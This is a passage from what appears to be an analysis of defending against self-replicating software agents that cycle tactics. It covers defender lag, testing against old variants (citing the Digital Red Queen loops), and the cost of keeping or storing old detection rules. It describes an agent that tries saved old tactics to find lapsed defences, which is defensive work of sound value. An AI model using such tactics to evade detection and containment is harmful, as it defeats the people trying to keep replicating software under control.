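| One-eighth of a cycle | 68% |
| A quarter | 50% |
| Half | 25% |

Defenders who always split their effort equally between the two defences would stop half of the copies. Following the copies' changes in tactics works better than this only if defenders lag by less than a quarter of a full cycle of tactics. With a lag of 30 days, the cycle would have to take more than 120 days. If it took 60 days, defenders who followed the copies would do half as well as those who never reacted. Keeping both defences fully active would stop every copy but take up to twice the effort.

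*Digital Red Queen* supports testing against old opponents as well as the latest one. Kumar and colleagues counted loops in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and found 77% fewer when each new warrior had to beat the last ten winners instead of only the latest. Defenders could likewise test each new defence against saved copies of old variants, so that fixing one weakness doesn't reopen another.

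Maintaining old defences probably matters more against software than against microbes. An agent that had saved its old tactics could try them all and quickly find any defence that had lapsed, as happened with the Srizbi botnet.

Some defences take much more money or work to maintain than others. A patched security hole normally stays closed without further work, so cycling is most likely where defences need continued spending or attention. Detection rules also produce false alarms. If each of 50 old rules wrongly flags a different 0.01% of an internet provider's 10 million customers, together they flag 50,000 people.

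Defenders could switch off the rules that cause the most false alarms and store them in case the old tactics return. In the first section's 30-day example, a stored rule would save the seven days of analysis and development, but detection and deployment would still take 23 days. A rule that was already running would stop the returning tactic immediately.
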